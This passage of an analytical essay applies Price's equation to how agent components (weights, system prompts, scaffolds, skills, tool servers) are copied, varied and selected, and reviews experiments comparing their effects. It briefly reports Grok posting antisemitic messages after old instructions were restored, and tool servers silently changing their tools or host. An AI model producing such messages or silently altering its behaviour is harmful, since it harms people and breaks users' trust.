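Neher and Shraiman (2009), in *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition*, found a much sharper change in simulated populations with many genes. They varied how often individuals mixed their genes with a partner's instead of copying themselves exactly. In one population of 500, successful genotypes formed large clones when 10% of offspring came from mixing, but genotypes were short-lived when 40% did. Selection acted on whole genotypes below a critical rate of mixing and on each gene's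 average effect above it. The critical rate was higher when the interaction effects between genes, which geneticists call epistasis, were stronger.

*Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) measures the strength of interactions by dividing the variance in success that comes from the parts' separate effects by the total variance. This ratio is 1 in Case 2 and 0 in Case 3. When it is 1, the separate effects explain all the variance, and in that sense selection acts on single parts however rarely people exchange them. When it is near 0, what selection acts on depends on how often people exchange parts.

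The transition that Neher and Shraiman describe becomes sharp only as the number of genes grows, and they simulated between 25 and 200. The transition should be more gradual in an agent with only a few exchangeable parts. Two of their other results may apply better to agents. Populations reached the highest fitness when mixing was just below the critical rate, because some mixing creates better combinations but too much destroys them. When interactions were concentrated in clusters of neighbouring genes, each cluster stayed together at intermediate mixing rates while whole clusters were exchanged. A persona and a set of rules that people copy in one folder could form such a cluster, even if owners change the model freely.

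### Parts that change during copying

Prompts often change as people copy them, so the full equation has a transmission term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

For each agent, Δz is the average z of its copies minus its own z, and E is the average over all the original agents. The character can also be a quantity, such as the number of rules in AGENTS.md. Δz is then the average number of rules the copies gained or lost.

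Suppose that in Case 2, a fifth of the copies of p lose the helpful instruction during editing and become q. Agents with p leave 75 copies, of which 15 change, so p ends with 60 out of 125, or 48%. Δz is −0.2 for agents with p and zero for the others, so the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.2) / 1.25 = −0.12. Selection adds ten points and editing removes twelve, so p becomes less common even though it helps its agents. If the same rates continued, p would settle at 40%, where the two effects cancel. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission.

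Because the transmission term includes the factor w, changes count only to the extent that they reach copies. If an owner ruins a prompt but nobody keeps or clones that agent, the ruined text has no effect on the next population. The philosopher Samir Okasha preferred a version of the equation that removes w from the transmission term and measures selection on the copies after editing. For the example above, it gives a gain of eight points from selection and a loss of ten from transmission. Both versions give the same net fall of two points, and Frank sees no reason to use only one.

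Editing can also improve a prompt. An agent might learn from its mistakes, revise its own AGENTS.md and pass on the revision when its owner clones it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection on fixed behaviours with two kinds of evolution in which improvements are heritable. In its model, selection alone can take arbitrarily long to establish the best behaviour if that behaviour starts out rare. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how rare it was at the start. Agents that also generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still if learning is effective enough, but if the test has the wrong target, more searching takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner. In the Price equation, inherited improvements would appear in the transmission term, so prompts could still be improving even if the covariance between their quality and copying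 were small.

Some agents have no ancestor in the population, such as a new installation with default files. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the equation to cover these newcomers. If 25 new agents with prompt q joined the 125 agents at the end of Case 2 (without the editing losses), 75 of the 150 agents would have p. Its share would be back at 50%, although agents with p had left more copies throughout.

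### Weekly prompts and quarterly weights

In the cases so far, all of an agent's parts are copied at the same time. Now suppose that owners revise their prompts every week, often by adopting a file that has worked for someone else, but replace the weights only once a quarter. The prompts then go through about 13 rounds of selection for each round the weights go through.

If all agents run A during the first quarter and p leaves 10% more copies a week than q, p would grow from 50% to 52% after one round and to about 78% after 13. The equation gives no change for the weights throughout the quarter, because z_A is 1 for every agent and so cannot covary with anything. The prompts are adapting to A as organisms might adapt to a constant temperature. Dawkins compared the other genes in a gene's environment to such a temperature.

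This calculation assumes that p's advantage stays at 10%. Frank stresses that Price's equation covers a single step, and that following a population for longer requires the rates for each further step. Here the rates change when the weights do. Suppose q has a 10% advantage under the next model, B. After another 13 weeks, p would be back at 50%.

A prompt that is never the best can win under such a schedule. If a third prompt, r, leaves 6% more copies than the weaker of p and q on either model, it loses to p while everyone runs A and to q while everyone runs B. But over the two quarters, r multiplies about 4.5-fold relative to a prompt that always does only as well as the weaker of p and q, while p and q each multiply about 3.5-fold. For the same reason, a personal agent whose owner changes models every month should favour prompts like r. However, r has to survive the first quarter, and it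 might disappear before the weights changed if p's advantage were much larger or the population were small.

The faster part can also affect selection on the slower one. At the end of the first quarter, 78% of the prompts are p, which suits A. Suppose owners now try B with their existing prompts, and agents whose prompt suits their model leave 1.1 copies while the others leave 1.0. Agents on A would average about 1.08 copies and agents on B about 1.02. A has this advantage of roughly 5% because it happened to be the model in place during thirteen weeks of prompt revision. Neither model would be better in a population with equal numbers of p and q.

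### Causes and definitions of a copy

A covariance between carrying a part and being copied doesn't show that the part caused the copying. Experienced owners might be more likely both to use p and to clone their agents for colleagues. Then p would spread even if its wording made no difference. The regression cannot correct for this unless someone has recorded the owners' experience. According to Frank, the basic division of change is purely descriptive and takes on a causal meaning only with further assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Assigning prompts to agents at random would be one way to justify such assumptions.

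*Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* uses Price's equation to study how institutions evolve in online communities, where the same problem arises. It interprets the fitness term as a cultural trait's payoff only where researchers can draw a direct causal link between the trait and a community's success.

A correct calculation can be misleading even without a hidden cause. Price's equation can separate selection between groups of agents from selection within them. Grouping the agents in Case 1 by model attributes 3.6 of p's ten points to differences between models and 6.4 to competition between prompts on the same model. But agents on A leave more copies only because more of them have p, and the regression shows that the model itself has no effect, so it would be a mistake to attribute the 3.6 points to the models themselves.

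Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared the equation to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than your opponent, which is always true and explains nothing. Gardner replies that the remark would be useful to a child who didn't know the aim of the game. The equation likewise defines selection but doesn't predict its course. Given the numbers of copies, it can show that A is hitchhiking in Case 1, but it can't explain why owners like p.

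The analyst must also decide what counts as a copy. Frank notes that the equation works with any assignment of descendants to ancestors, even an arbitrary one, and that a descendant can be divided among several ancestors. An AGENTS.md that an owner assembled from two other files could count as half a copy of each. The analyst must also count copies that pass between existing agents, as plasmids do between bacteria, or a skill that spreads mainly by installation will seem unsuccessful.

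Whether edited copies count as descendants can change how much selection there appears to be. In the editing example, 15 of the 75 copies of p lost the helpful instruction. If those 15 count as altered descendants of p, selection added ten points to p's share and transmission removed twelve. If the editing was so heavy that they count as new texts without ancestors, agents with p left only 60 copies, or 1.2 each. Selection then added four points and the new texts removed six. The share of p falls from 50% to 48% either way, and the equation doesn't determine which description to use.

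## Whether each part has its own record of copying

Using Price's equation requires knowing which copies came from which originals. For the parts of an agent, this information comes from tags on a model-sharing site, dated pages from developers, version histories of code, and comparisons of skill files that nobody labelled as copies. A useful record would show that differences between copies are passed on to later copies. A thousand copies of an unchanged file don't show this, and neither do similar files that people wrote independently.

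### Open weights

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted over a million of them in 2024, according to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found 1.86 million when they surveyed the site for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

Anyone can download an exact copy of an open model, and many people upload versions they have fine-tuned or otherwise altered. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that works alongside the parent model's weights, and a merge combines the weights of several models. Uploaders can tag a derivative with its parent's name, and Laufer and colleagues built family trees from these tags.

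The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's original had 18 children, of which five were fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, and one left many more descendants than the other. Across the site, quantized models and adapters are far less likely than fine-tuned models to become parents, so most leave no descendants in practice. Some lines of descent on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

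Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, the structured entries such as licence, task and language. They used only fine-tuned models, which have one parent each, and scored each pair by the terms their entries shared, giving rare terms more weight. Relatives were much more alike than models chosen at random, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

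Random copying errors would leave siblings less similar to each other than to their parent, the opposite of what Laufer and colleagues found. Suppose a parent has 100 entries and each child changes ten of them at random. Each child then shares 90 entries with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because their changes mostly fall in different places. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is fast and has a direction.

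The direction of change is clearest in single traits. Parent and child had different licences in about 15% of 320,065 pairs. One ordering of the twenty most common licences, mostly from restrictive and commercial to more permissive, fits 84% of those changes. Some of the changes may breach the terms of the parent's licence. The declared task changed in 23% of pairs. Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents and drift towards English alone, and their documentation is about half as long as their parents'.

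All of these are labels, though, and a licence, for example, is not stored in the weights. Training software may also fill in the same tags for every model it produces, which would make siblings alike even if they inherited nothing from their parent. About 30% of derivatives have documentation marked as automatically generated, so this is a real possibility.

The family trees are therefore strong evidence that open models have descendants and that some have many more than others, but weaker evidence about why. A fine-tuned model inherits weights from its parent because its training starts from the parent's file, but the metadata can't show which inherited differences led people to choose that parent. Which model counts as the most successful also depends on the measure, since FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most children, while the most downloaded model detects explicit images.

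The trees also miss many relationships. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B count as founders of separate families because each is a base model, although one company released both. More seriously, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin. It proposes recovering the trees from the weights, by grouping models with similar weights and then using other patterns in the weights to place each model in its tree. If this method works reliably, it can trace an open model's ancestry even when the uploader leaves out the tag, and it could help settle legal disputes about whose model came first.

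### Closed weights

Only the developer copies closed weights, so outsiders see little more than names and dates. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, about ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and five months after Fable 5. They also record that Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, after which requests to either model returned an error. Both models' identifiers contain the date 14 May 2025, so they lasted about thirteen months.

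The developer knows whether Fable 5.2 began from Fable 5.1's weights or from a new training run, but an outsider can't tell from the version number.

The number of agents running a closed model can also fall to zero overnight for reasons unrelated to performance. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. An agent set to use Fable 5 would have lost its model for nearly three weeks but kept all its other parts.

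### System prompts

The dates of the suspension come from a passage in Claude's system prompt, which Willison quotes in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*. Anthropic had to put the information there because the suspension happened after the model's training data ended. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company revises the prompts for its chat apps from time to time, and the company publishes dated versions. Comparing the dates shows how often the text changed while the weights stayed the same.

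- **Opus 4:** two updates under one version number, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*.
- **Haiku 4.5:** one update, on 18 January 2026, three months after the original of 15 October 2025.
- **Opus 5:** at least one update. The first prompt, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), has the date 24 July 2026, and a later one, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has the date 9 November.

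The two Opus 5 prompts open with the same sentences, but the later one adds a description of voice mode and lists Fable 5.2 among the available models. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 the same day, so releasing one set of weights changed the prompt used with another.

These revisions are much less frequent than the weekly ones in the earlier calculation. Two updates in Opus 4's thirteen months is a slower pace than Anthropic's release of new models. An owner who keeps adjusting AGENTS.md may well make changes more often. Git can record every change, but that history normally stays in the owner's private backup, where researchers can't see it.

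The prompt text also carries over from one set of weights to another. Anthropic published prompts dated 5 August 2025 for both Opus 4 and the new Opus 4.1. The openings of *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025) and *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) match almost word for word, apart from the model names. An analysis from the publisher O'Reilly likewise found the Claude 4 prompt nearly identical to the Claude 3.7 prompt.

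Changes in the weights may explain some of the few differences between those two prompts. The older prompt contained short instructions that corrected known mistakes, which O'Reilly had guessed were temporary fixes. All of them were missing from the Claude 4 prompt. One standard trap was to ask how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", and the new model answered correctly without help. Apparently training had made instructions redundant that were useful with the earlier weights.

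Other changes have nothing to do with a model's abilities. The prompt for Fable 5.1 has a long new section that forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, and Willison doubts it is a coincidence that two music publishers had just sued Anthropic. He has turned Anthropic's published prompts into a git history, artificially dated to match their publication, so anyone can see which lines each version kept. The archive goes back to July 2024 (Willison 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*).

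This record has two gaps. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending abusive conversations, the model described rules that the published text doesn't contain. The prompt updates also don't apply to the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. An OpenClaw agent running on Opus 5 through the API therefore has the same weights as the chat app but not the same prompt.

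Anthropic's prompts show inherited variation, since most lines carry over from one version to the next, including lines that were altered earlier, but they don't show competition. If the company replaces the old prompt everywhere at once, each running copy has exactly one successor, and no version leaves more copies than another. In the Price equation, the covariance term is then zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change.

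A prompt can change and change back within a day. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI publicly blamed an update to the code around the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update had accidentally restored old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI removed the update after 16 hours.

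The variant appeared and was removed without any new weights. The old wording had stayed in the code after xAI stopped using it, and a change to the scaffold brought it back, so a prompt can disappear from every running agent without its line of descent ending. A variant that lasts 16 hours would also be easy to miss in an archive whose entries are months apart.

### Scaffolds

Scaffolds often have the most complete records, because programmers keep code in git. Each saved change, or commit, refers to the one before it. OpenClaw's history had 17,000 commits when *Personality Self-Replicators* appeared, no later than mid-March 2026. That averages more than a hundred a day since the program's first release in November 2025.

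OpenClaw also had 51,000 forks at that time. A fork is a copy of the whole code repository under another person's account on GitHub, where OpenClaw's developers publish the code. It starts as an exact copy, including the original's history, so its ancestry is certain.

However, the number of forks is a poor measure of how far the scaffold has spread. Anyone can make a fork and never run it, and programmers often make one only to send a correction to the original. People can also install OpenClaw with its installation script, without making a fork. Forks don't spread personas either, since an agent's personality files are not part of the repository.

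A fork contributes variation only if its owner commits a change that the original lacks, and that variation is inherited only if someone else then copies the fork. The 51,000 forks include both altered and untouched ones. They would be easy to separate by using Git to list the commits in each fork that the original lacks. Without that separation, the forks are evidence only of repeated copying, and the evidence of inherited change comes from the main repository.

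Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, has a less open history because Anthropic doesn't release its source code, but some of its text is visible while it runs. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the text before and after version 2.0, which Anthropic launched in September 2025 alongside a new model, Sonnet 4.5.

| Text in Claude Code | Lines before | Removed | Added | Lines after | Share of new text already in the old version |
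|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 188 | 26 | 7 | 169 | 96% |
| Tool descriptions | 869 | 88 | 70 | 851 | 92% |

So well over 90% of the text Sonnet 4.5 received came unchanged from a version written for earlier models. A line-by-line comparison probably understates how much was inherited, because it counts a line with one changed word as a removal and an addition.

In the public records, the scaffold changes fastest, well ahead of the chat prompts. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.186 by 22 June 2026, according to Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a public list of 515 prompts from inside the program. Unless Anthropic skipped many version numbers, it had published more than four releases a week since version 2.0. At that rate, the scaffold would have gone through about forty releases in the ten weeks between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

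Fast replacement can happen without strong selection. Claude Code, like Anthropic's chat prompts, has one official line of versions, and a new release replaces the last one because Anthropic publishes it. Selection among releases would require users to keep some old versions and abandon others, and a list of version numbers doesn't show whether they do.

### Skills

Skills come closest to a large population of competing variants. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of 2026. Anyone can copy a skill, edit it and publish it under a new name. Registries generally don't record where a skill came from, so researchers have to infer descent from the text.

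In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, a registry that collects skill files from GitHub. They built a program that splits each skill into its header, instructions and code, measures how similar two skills are in each part, and estimates the probability that one is a clone of the other. To train and test it, they used 150 pairs of clones and 150 pairs of unrelated skills. Half of the clone pairs came from GitHub forks, where the ancestry is known, and the researchers created the other half by altering copies of skills.

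Some of the forks show how differences enter and persist. One author took a spreadsheet skill of about 10,600 characters and added 2,700 more, leaving its workflow unchanged. Another reorganised a skill for testing website security, moving all 26 code blocks out of the main file and replacing the instructions with links. Very little of the original was left in that file, but the header still named the skill's first author. Like the harmless "evs." in Hintze's replicating programs, the name marks descent without affecting what the skill does.

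In the whole collection, 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates, and 66.8% had at least one clone of some kind. In 95% of the 1.06 million clone pairs, the two skills belonged to different authors. Among clones with similar names, only 3% of pairs were identical. Accounts that republish other people's skills in bulk explain part of the cloning, but 56.1% of skills still had a clone after the ten largest accounts were removed.

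Zhu and colleagues caution that similarity doesn't prove descent, since two authors may write similar instructions for the same task. File length hints at copying, because only 40% of skills shorter than 500 bytes had a clone, compared with 85% of those above 30 kilobytes. If coincidence alone explained the matches, we would expect more clones among short skills, which are easier to write twice by accident. But long documents on one subject also share a lot of vocabulary, which could lead the program to mistake them for clones, and the researchers draw no causal conclusion from the pattern.

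The total number of clone pairs is less certain than it looks, because the program had to judge about 5 billion pairs. If it wrongly called one unrelated pair in 10,000 a clone, it would produce 500,000 false pairs, nearly half of all it found. A test with 150 unrelated pairs can't detect an error rate that low. The largest group of linked skills is also unlikely to be one family, because it contains 61,651 skills, almost half the collection. Such a group can form when A resembles B and B resembles C, even if A and C have little in common.

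Identifying exact duplicates doesn't depend on the program's judgement, but the figures for them differ. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) downloaded 1,434,046 skills from the same registry in June 2026 and found only 0.52% with identical content. That is about 7,500 files, fewer than the 20,016 duplicates in the much smaller collection that Zhu and colleagues used. Growth in the number of original skills could reduce the percentage of duplicates but not their number. Either many copies had disappeared or changed, the registry had changed what it lists, or the two studies defined identical content differently.

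*SkillCenter* (2026) also found few copies. Its set of skills from ClawHub contained 45 verbatim duplicates and 51 pairs with nearly the same wording. One skill, "agent-community-news", appeared unchanged in two listings. But *SkillCenter* used a test of shared wording, and a similar test missed about a third of the known clones in the trial by Zhu and colleagues. If most people edit what they copy, tests for identical or nearly identical files will miss much of the inheritance.

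Some skills also appear to be copied much more than others. The top 10% of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads, according to Xiong and Zhang, while 77.86% of skills had no stars and no comments. Downloads measure copying more directly than listings do, because a registry can keep an unused skill indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues compared similarly named clones by length, amount of code and how much of the file was instructions, though a skill that is more complete by these measures isn't necessarily better. In families of three or more clones, 67% of skills were still listed despite having a relative that was at least as complete on all three measures and more complete on at least one.

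Skills therefore meet more of the conditions for selection than most other parts, because people copy them, many of the copies differ, and downloads are very unequal. The missing step is to follow related variants over time and check whether the differences between them affect how often people install them.

### Tool servers

An agent's tool configuration may also point to a server that someone else runs. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted 8,401 valid projects across six markets and classed more than half as abandoned or of low value. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the official public registry alone listed 21,643 servers, with 72,606 records of their versions.

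Kraishan compared successive versions of each server. Of the servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed what they advertise, and 40.6% did so silently. Another 4.2% redirected their address to a different host while keeping their identity in the registry, and the protocol never shows this change to agents that have the server installed.

This makes the configuration file a misleading record. An owner can copy it to ten new agents, and by next month the server's operator may have changed the tools of all eleven. The file contains only a name, as the settings for a hosted model do, and the server behind that name has its own history. Kraishan's census follows that history under each registered name. It doesn't measure copying between servers, so it can't show whether two similar servers share an ancestor or whether their authors wrote them separately.

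### The records compared

| Part | Who copies it, and how exactly | Where changes come from | How often it changes | Can outsiders trace descent? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone, exactly | Fine-tuning, quantization, merging | New versions join the old ones | Often, from tags or from the weights | Inherited variation and very unequal numbers of descendants |
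| Closed weights | The developer only | The developer's training | Fable: every ten to twelve weeks | No | A series of versions with unknown ancestry |
| Developer's chat prompt | The developer only | Staff edits after new models, lawsuits or faults | Opus 4: twice in thirteen months | Mostly, by comparing dated texts | Inherited changes in one line, without visible rivals |
| Owner's prompt files | The owner and anyone given the files, exactly if cloned | Edits by the owner or the agent | Unknown | Only with access to the owner's backup | Little in public |
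| Scaffold | Users, exactly | Programmers' commits | Claude Code: over four releases a week | Yes, if the code is open | Inherited changes in the main line, and an unknown amount in forks |
| Skills | Other authors, usually with edits; installers | Edits and additions by each new author | Unknown | Sometimes, through forks or names left in the text | Inherited variation in known forks; elsewhere a mixture of copying and possible independent writing |
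| MCP servers | Owners copy the name; the operator keeps the server | The operator's updates | About half of those with several versions changed what they advertise | Only within one server's history | Changes under a fixed name, with copying between servers unmeasured |

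## How much each part changes what an agent does

The copying records show inherited variation in weights, prompts and skills, but selection can favour a variant only if it affects how well an agent performs. If two SOUL.md files led to identical results, neither would have an advantage, however faithfully people copied them. Researchers can measure a part's effect by changing only that part and comparing the agents.

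### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents, twelve of which differed from the default agent in SOUL.md, the model or AGENTS.md. Each agent had roughly 400 sessions, about 20 minutes apart. In each session, it read new posts on Moltbook, commented on some and wrote its own post if it had something to say.

The four SOUL.md files described very different characters. Explainer believes every question deserves a complete answer, Contrarian looks for objections nobody has raised, Mirror adopts the tone of whoever it talks to, and Oracle speaks rarely and doesn't explain itself.

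The AGENTS.md files varied two settings. Maverick and Drifter could post freely, while Sentinel and Ghost had to check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe. Only Maverick and Sentinel kept memory files between sessions.

| Part changed | Agent | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
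| None | Default, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.93 | 7.81 | 10.84 | 8 |
| SOUL.md | Oracle | 9.30 | 0.00 | 3.20 | 5 |
| SOUL.md | Mirror | 84.25 | 4.82 | 7.65 | 4 |
| SOUL.md | Contrarian | 122.10 | 23.37 | 32.70 | 7 |
| SOUL.md | Explainer | 261.47 | 6.17 | 10.59 | 9 |
| Model | GPT 5.4 | 95.60 | 0.00 | 15.37 | 1 |
| Model | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144.48 | 2.64 | 13.62 | 6 |
| Model | Sonnet 4.6 | 190.85 | 1.59 | 20.21 | 1 |
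| Model | Opus 4.7 | 215.87 | 2.11 | 16.32 | 5 |
| AGENTS.md | Drifter | 66.24 | 5.05 | 5.75 | 5 |
| AGENTS.md | Sentinel | 84.50 | 4.95 | 4.84 | 4 |
| AGENTS.md | Maverick | 88.99 | 18.56 | 6.25 | 8 |
| AGENTS.md | Ghost | 93.15 | 5.33 | 6.99 | 11 |

Disagreement phrases include "however" and "I disagree". The researchers also counted hedging phrases such as "maybe", which were rare for every agent.

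Average length varied by a factor of 28 across the personality files, from 9.30 to 261.47 words. Across the models, including the default agent's, it varied by a factor of 2.3, from 91.93 to 215.87 words. Across the four AGENTS.md agents, it varied by a factor of only 1.4. Wilson and colleagues therefore call personality the dominant influence on behaviour in their abstract, although they later write that no layer of the configuration dominates universally.

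The AGENTS.md results are the oddest. Ghost took part in eleven communities, more than any other agent, although its rules discouraged joining new ones without careful consideration. Sentinel, which had the same cautious rules but kept its memory, took part in only four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't get into the habit of returning to the same places. Ghost also had a rule to keep responses short, yet it wrote the longest posts of the four agents. Oracle's instructions to be brief worked much better, perhaps because they took up nearly its whole file, while Ghost's was one line in a long list.

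### Whether the personality file dominates

The 28-fold range depends heavily on Oracle. Without it, the longest average in the personality comparison is 3.1 times the shortest. Without Oracle and Explainer, the averages range from Mirror's 84.25 words to Contrarian's 122.10, a factor of 1.4, which is smaller than the range across models. Oracle's file includes a preference for one precise sentence over a paragraph and a ban on questions, so its average of nine words and no question marks mainly shows that Gemini followed the file. A rule in AGENTS.md limiting every reply to ten words might have had a similar effect, so the experiment compares particular instructions more than it compares the two files.

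The ranking also changes with the measure. Agents with different personality files took part in between four and nine communities. Among agents on different models, those on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 took part only in the General community, while the default agent took part in eight. Wilson and colleagues call the model's effect on this measure surprisingly small, but the table seems to support the opposite conclusion.

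Some of these comparisons also involve more than one change, because the wake-up sentence differed between groups. The AGENTS.md group's sentence pointed to its operational rules, while the default agent's pointed to SOUL.md. All four AGENTS.md agents used fewer disagreement phrases than the default agent. Their new rules could explain this, but so could the wake-up sentence, which sent the default agent to a SOUL.md that encourages it to have opinions and disagree. The four agents in the model group had the same wake-up sentence, and they still differed more than twofold in length. (Their models could hold different amounts of text before OpenClaw condensed the history, which may also have mattered.)

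Each configuration had only one agent, so while four hundred sessions can give a good estimate of how that agent behaved, they can't show how much a second agent with the same files would have differed. The sessions affected one another, since an agent could return to a conversation it had started earlier. The agents weren't independent either, because the ones on Sonnet and GPT replied to each other on Moltbook.

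Every new personality ran on Gemini, and every new model had the default personality, so the study can't show whether Oracle would be as terse on Opus 4.7, or whether some models follow SOUL.md more closely than others. It did test combinations of autonomy and memory settings within AGENTS.md, and the two seem to interact. Without memory, the number of communities fell from eight to five for the free agents and rose from four to eleven for the cautious ones. There was only one agent for each combination, so this could be chance.

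### One model in two harnesses

Owners usually care more about whether an agent completes a task than about how many words it uses. ARC-AGI-3 tests task completion with unfamiliar turn-based games whose goal and rules the agent has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

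The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and Astra keeps only what it writes in visible notes. It may have to work out again any conclusion it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction). Where Astra solved a game at the same setting in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

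OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, benefited from the same two features in July.

Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published results for all six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
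|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At the same effort setting, changing the harness added between 36 and 81 points. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any in the adapter. Part of this interaction effect arises because the adapter scores were already close to 100% and had almost no room to rise.

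People can easily mistake a gain from the harness for a gain from the weights. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9%, which depended partly on an adapter, and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra still leads by 62.7% to 7.8% when both use the Standard harness. But an owner who chose Astra because of the 99.9% would be crediting the weights with the adapter's contribution too. The weights would then gain users partly by hitchhiking on a harness that those users might not have.

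### Crossing models with scaffolds

Testing whether a scaffold helps all models equally requires running several models in each of several scaffolds. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) took a step towards this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

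On two other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a specialised scaffold with a general-purpose one of their own. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on repairing software. However, only four of the nine benchmarks had two scaffolds, and the researchers discarded one of those scaffolds because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

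That scaffold belonged to τ-bench, a test of customer service. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models in four scaffolds on another set of τ-bench tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. In three of the scaffolds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task, and in the fourth it won by three. With one attempt at each of 15 tasks, such gaps could easily be luck. The fourth scaffold also puts worked examples in the prompt, and a scaffold of that type had leaked answers in the earlier study.

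Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed a larger release of the leaderboard's data, with 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. They estimated how reliable the rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of model–scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. Rankings of the models alone scored lower, between 0.148 and 0.841, because a model's position could change with the scaffold.

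Adding more tasks does little to solve this. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V_M / (V_M + V_MS / n)

where V_M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, V_MS is the variance from interactions between model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a test with one scaffold can never exceed 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds it can reach 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. On Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

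At least on some benchmarks, these results support the combination view, in which success depends on the pairing of model and scaffold. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds was 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce papers. Scaffolds could also change which tasks an agent solved without raising its total score, so owners with different work might reasonably prefer different scaffolds.

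### A complete grid

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in each of five harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code) on 107 medical tasks. Each model-harness pair attempted every task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks, time limit and each model's weights stayed the same across harnesses. But each harness kept its own built-in prompts and tool formats, so "harness" here means all the parts that its makers ship together.

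They divided each average score y into

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

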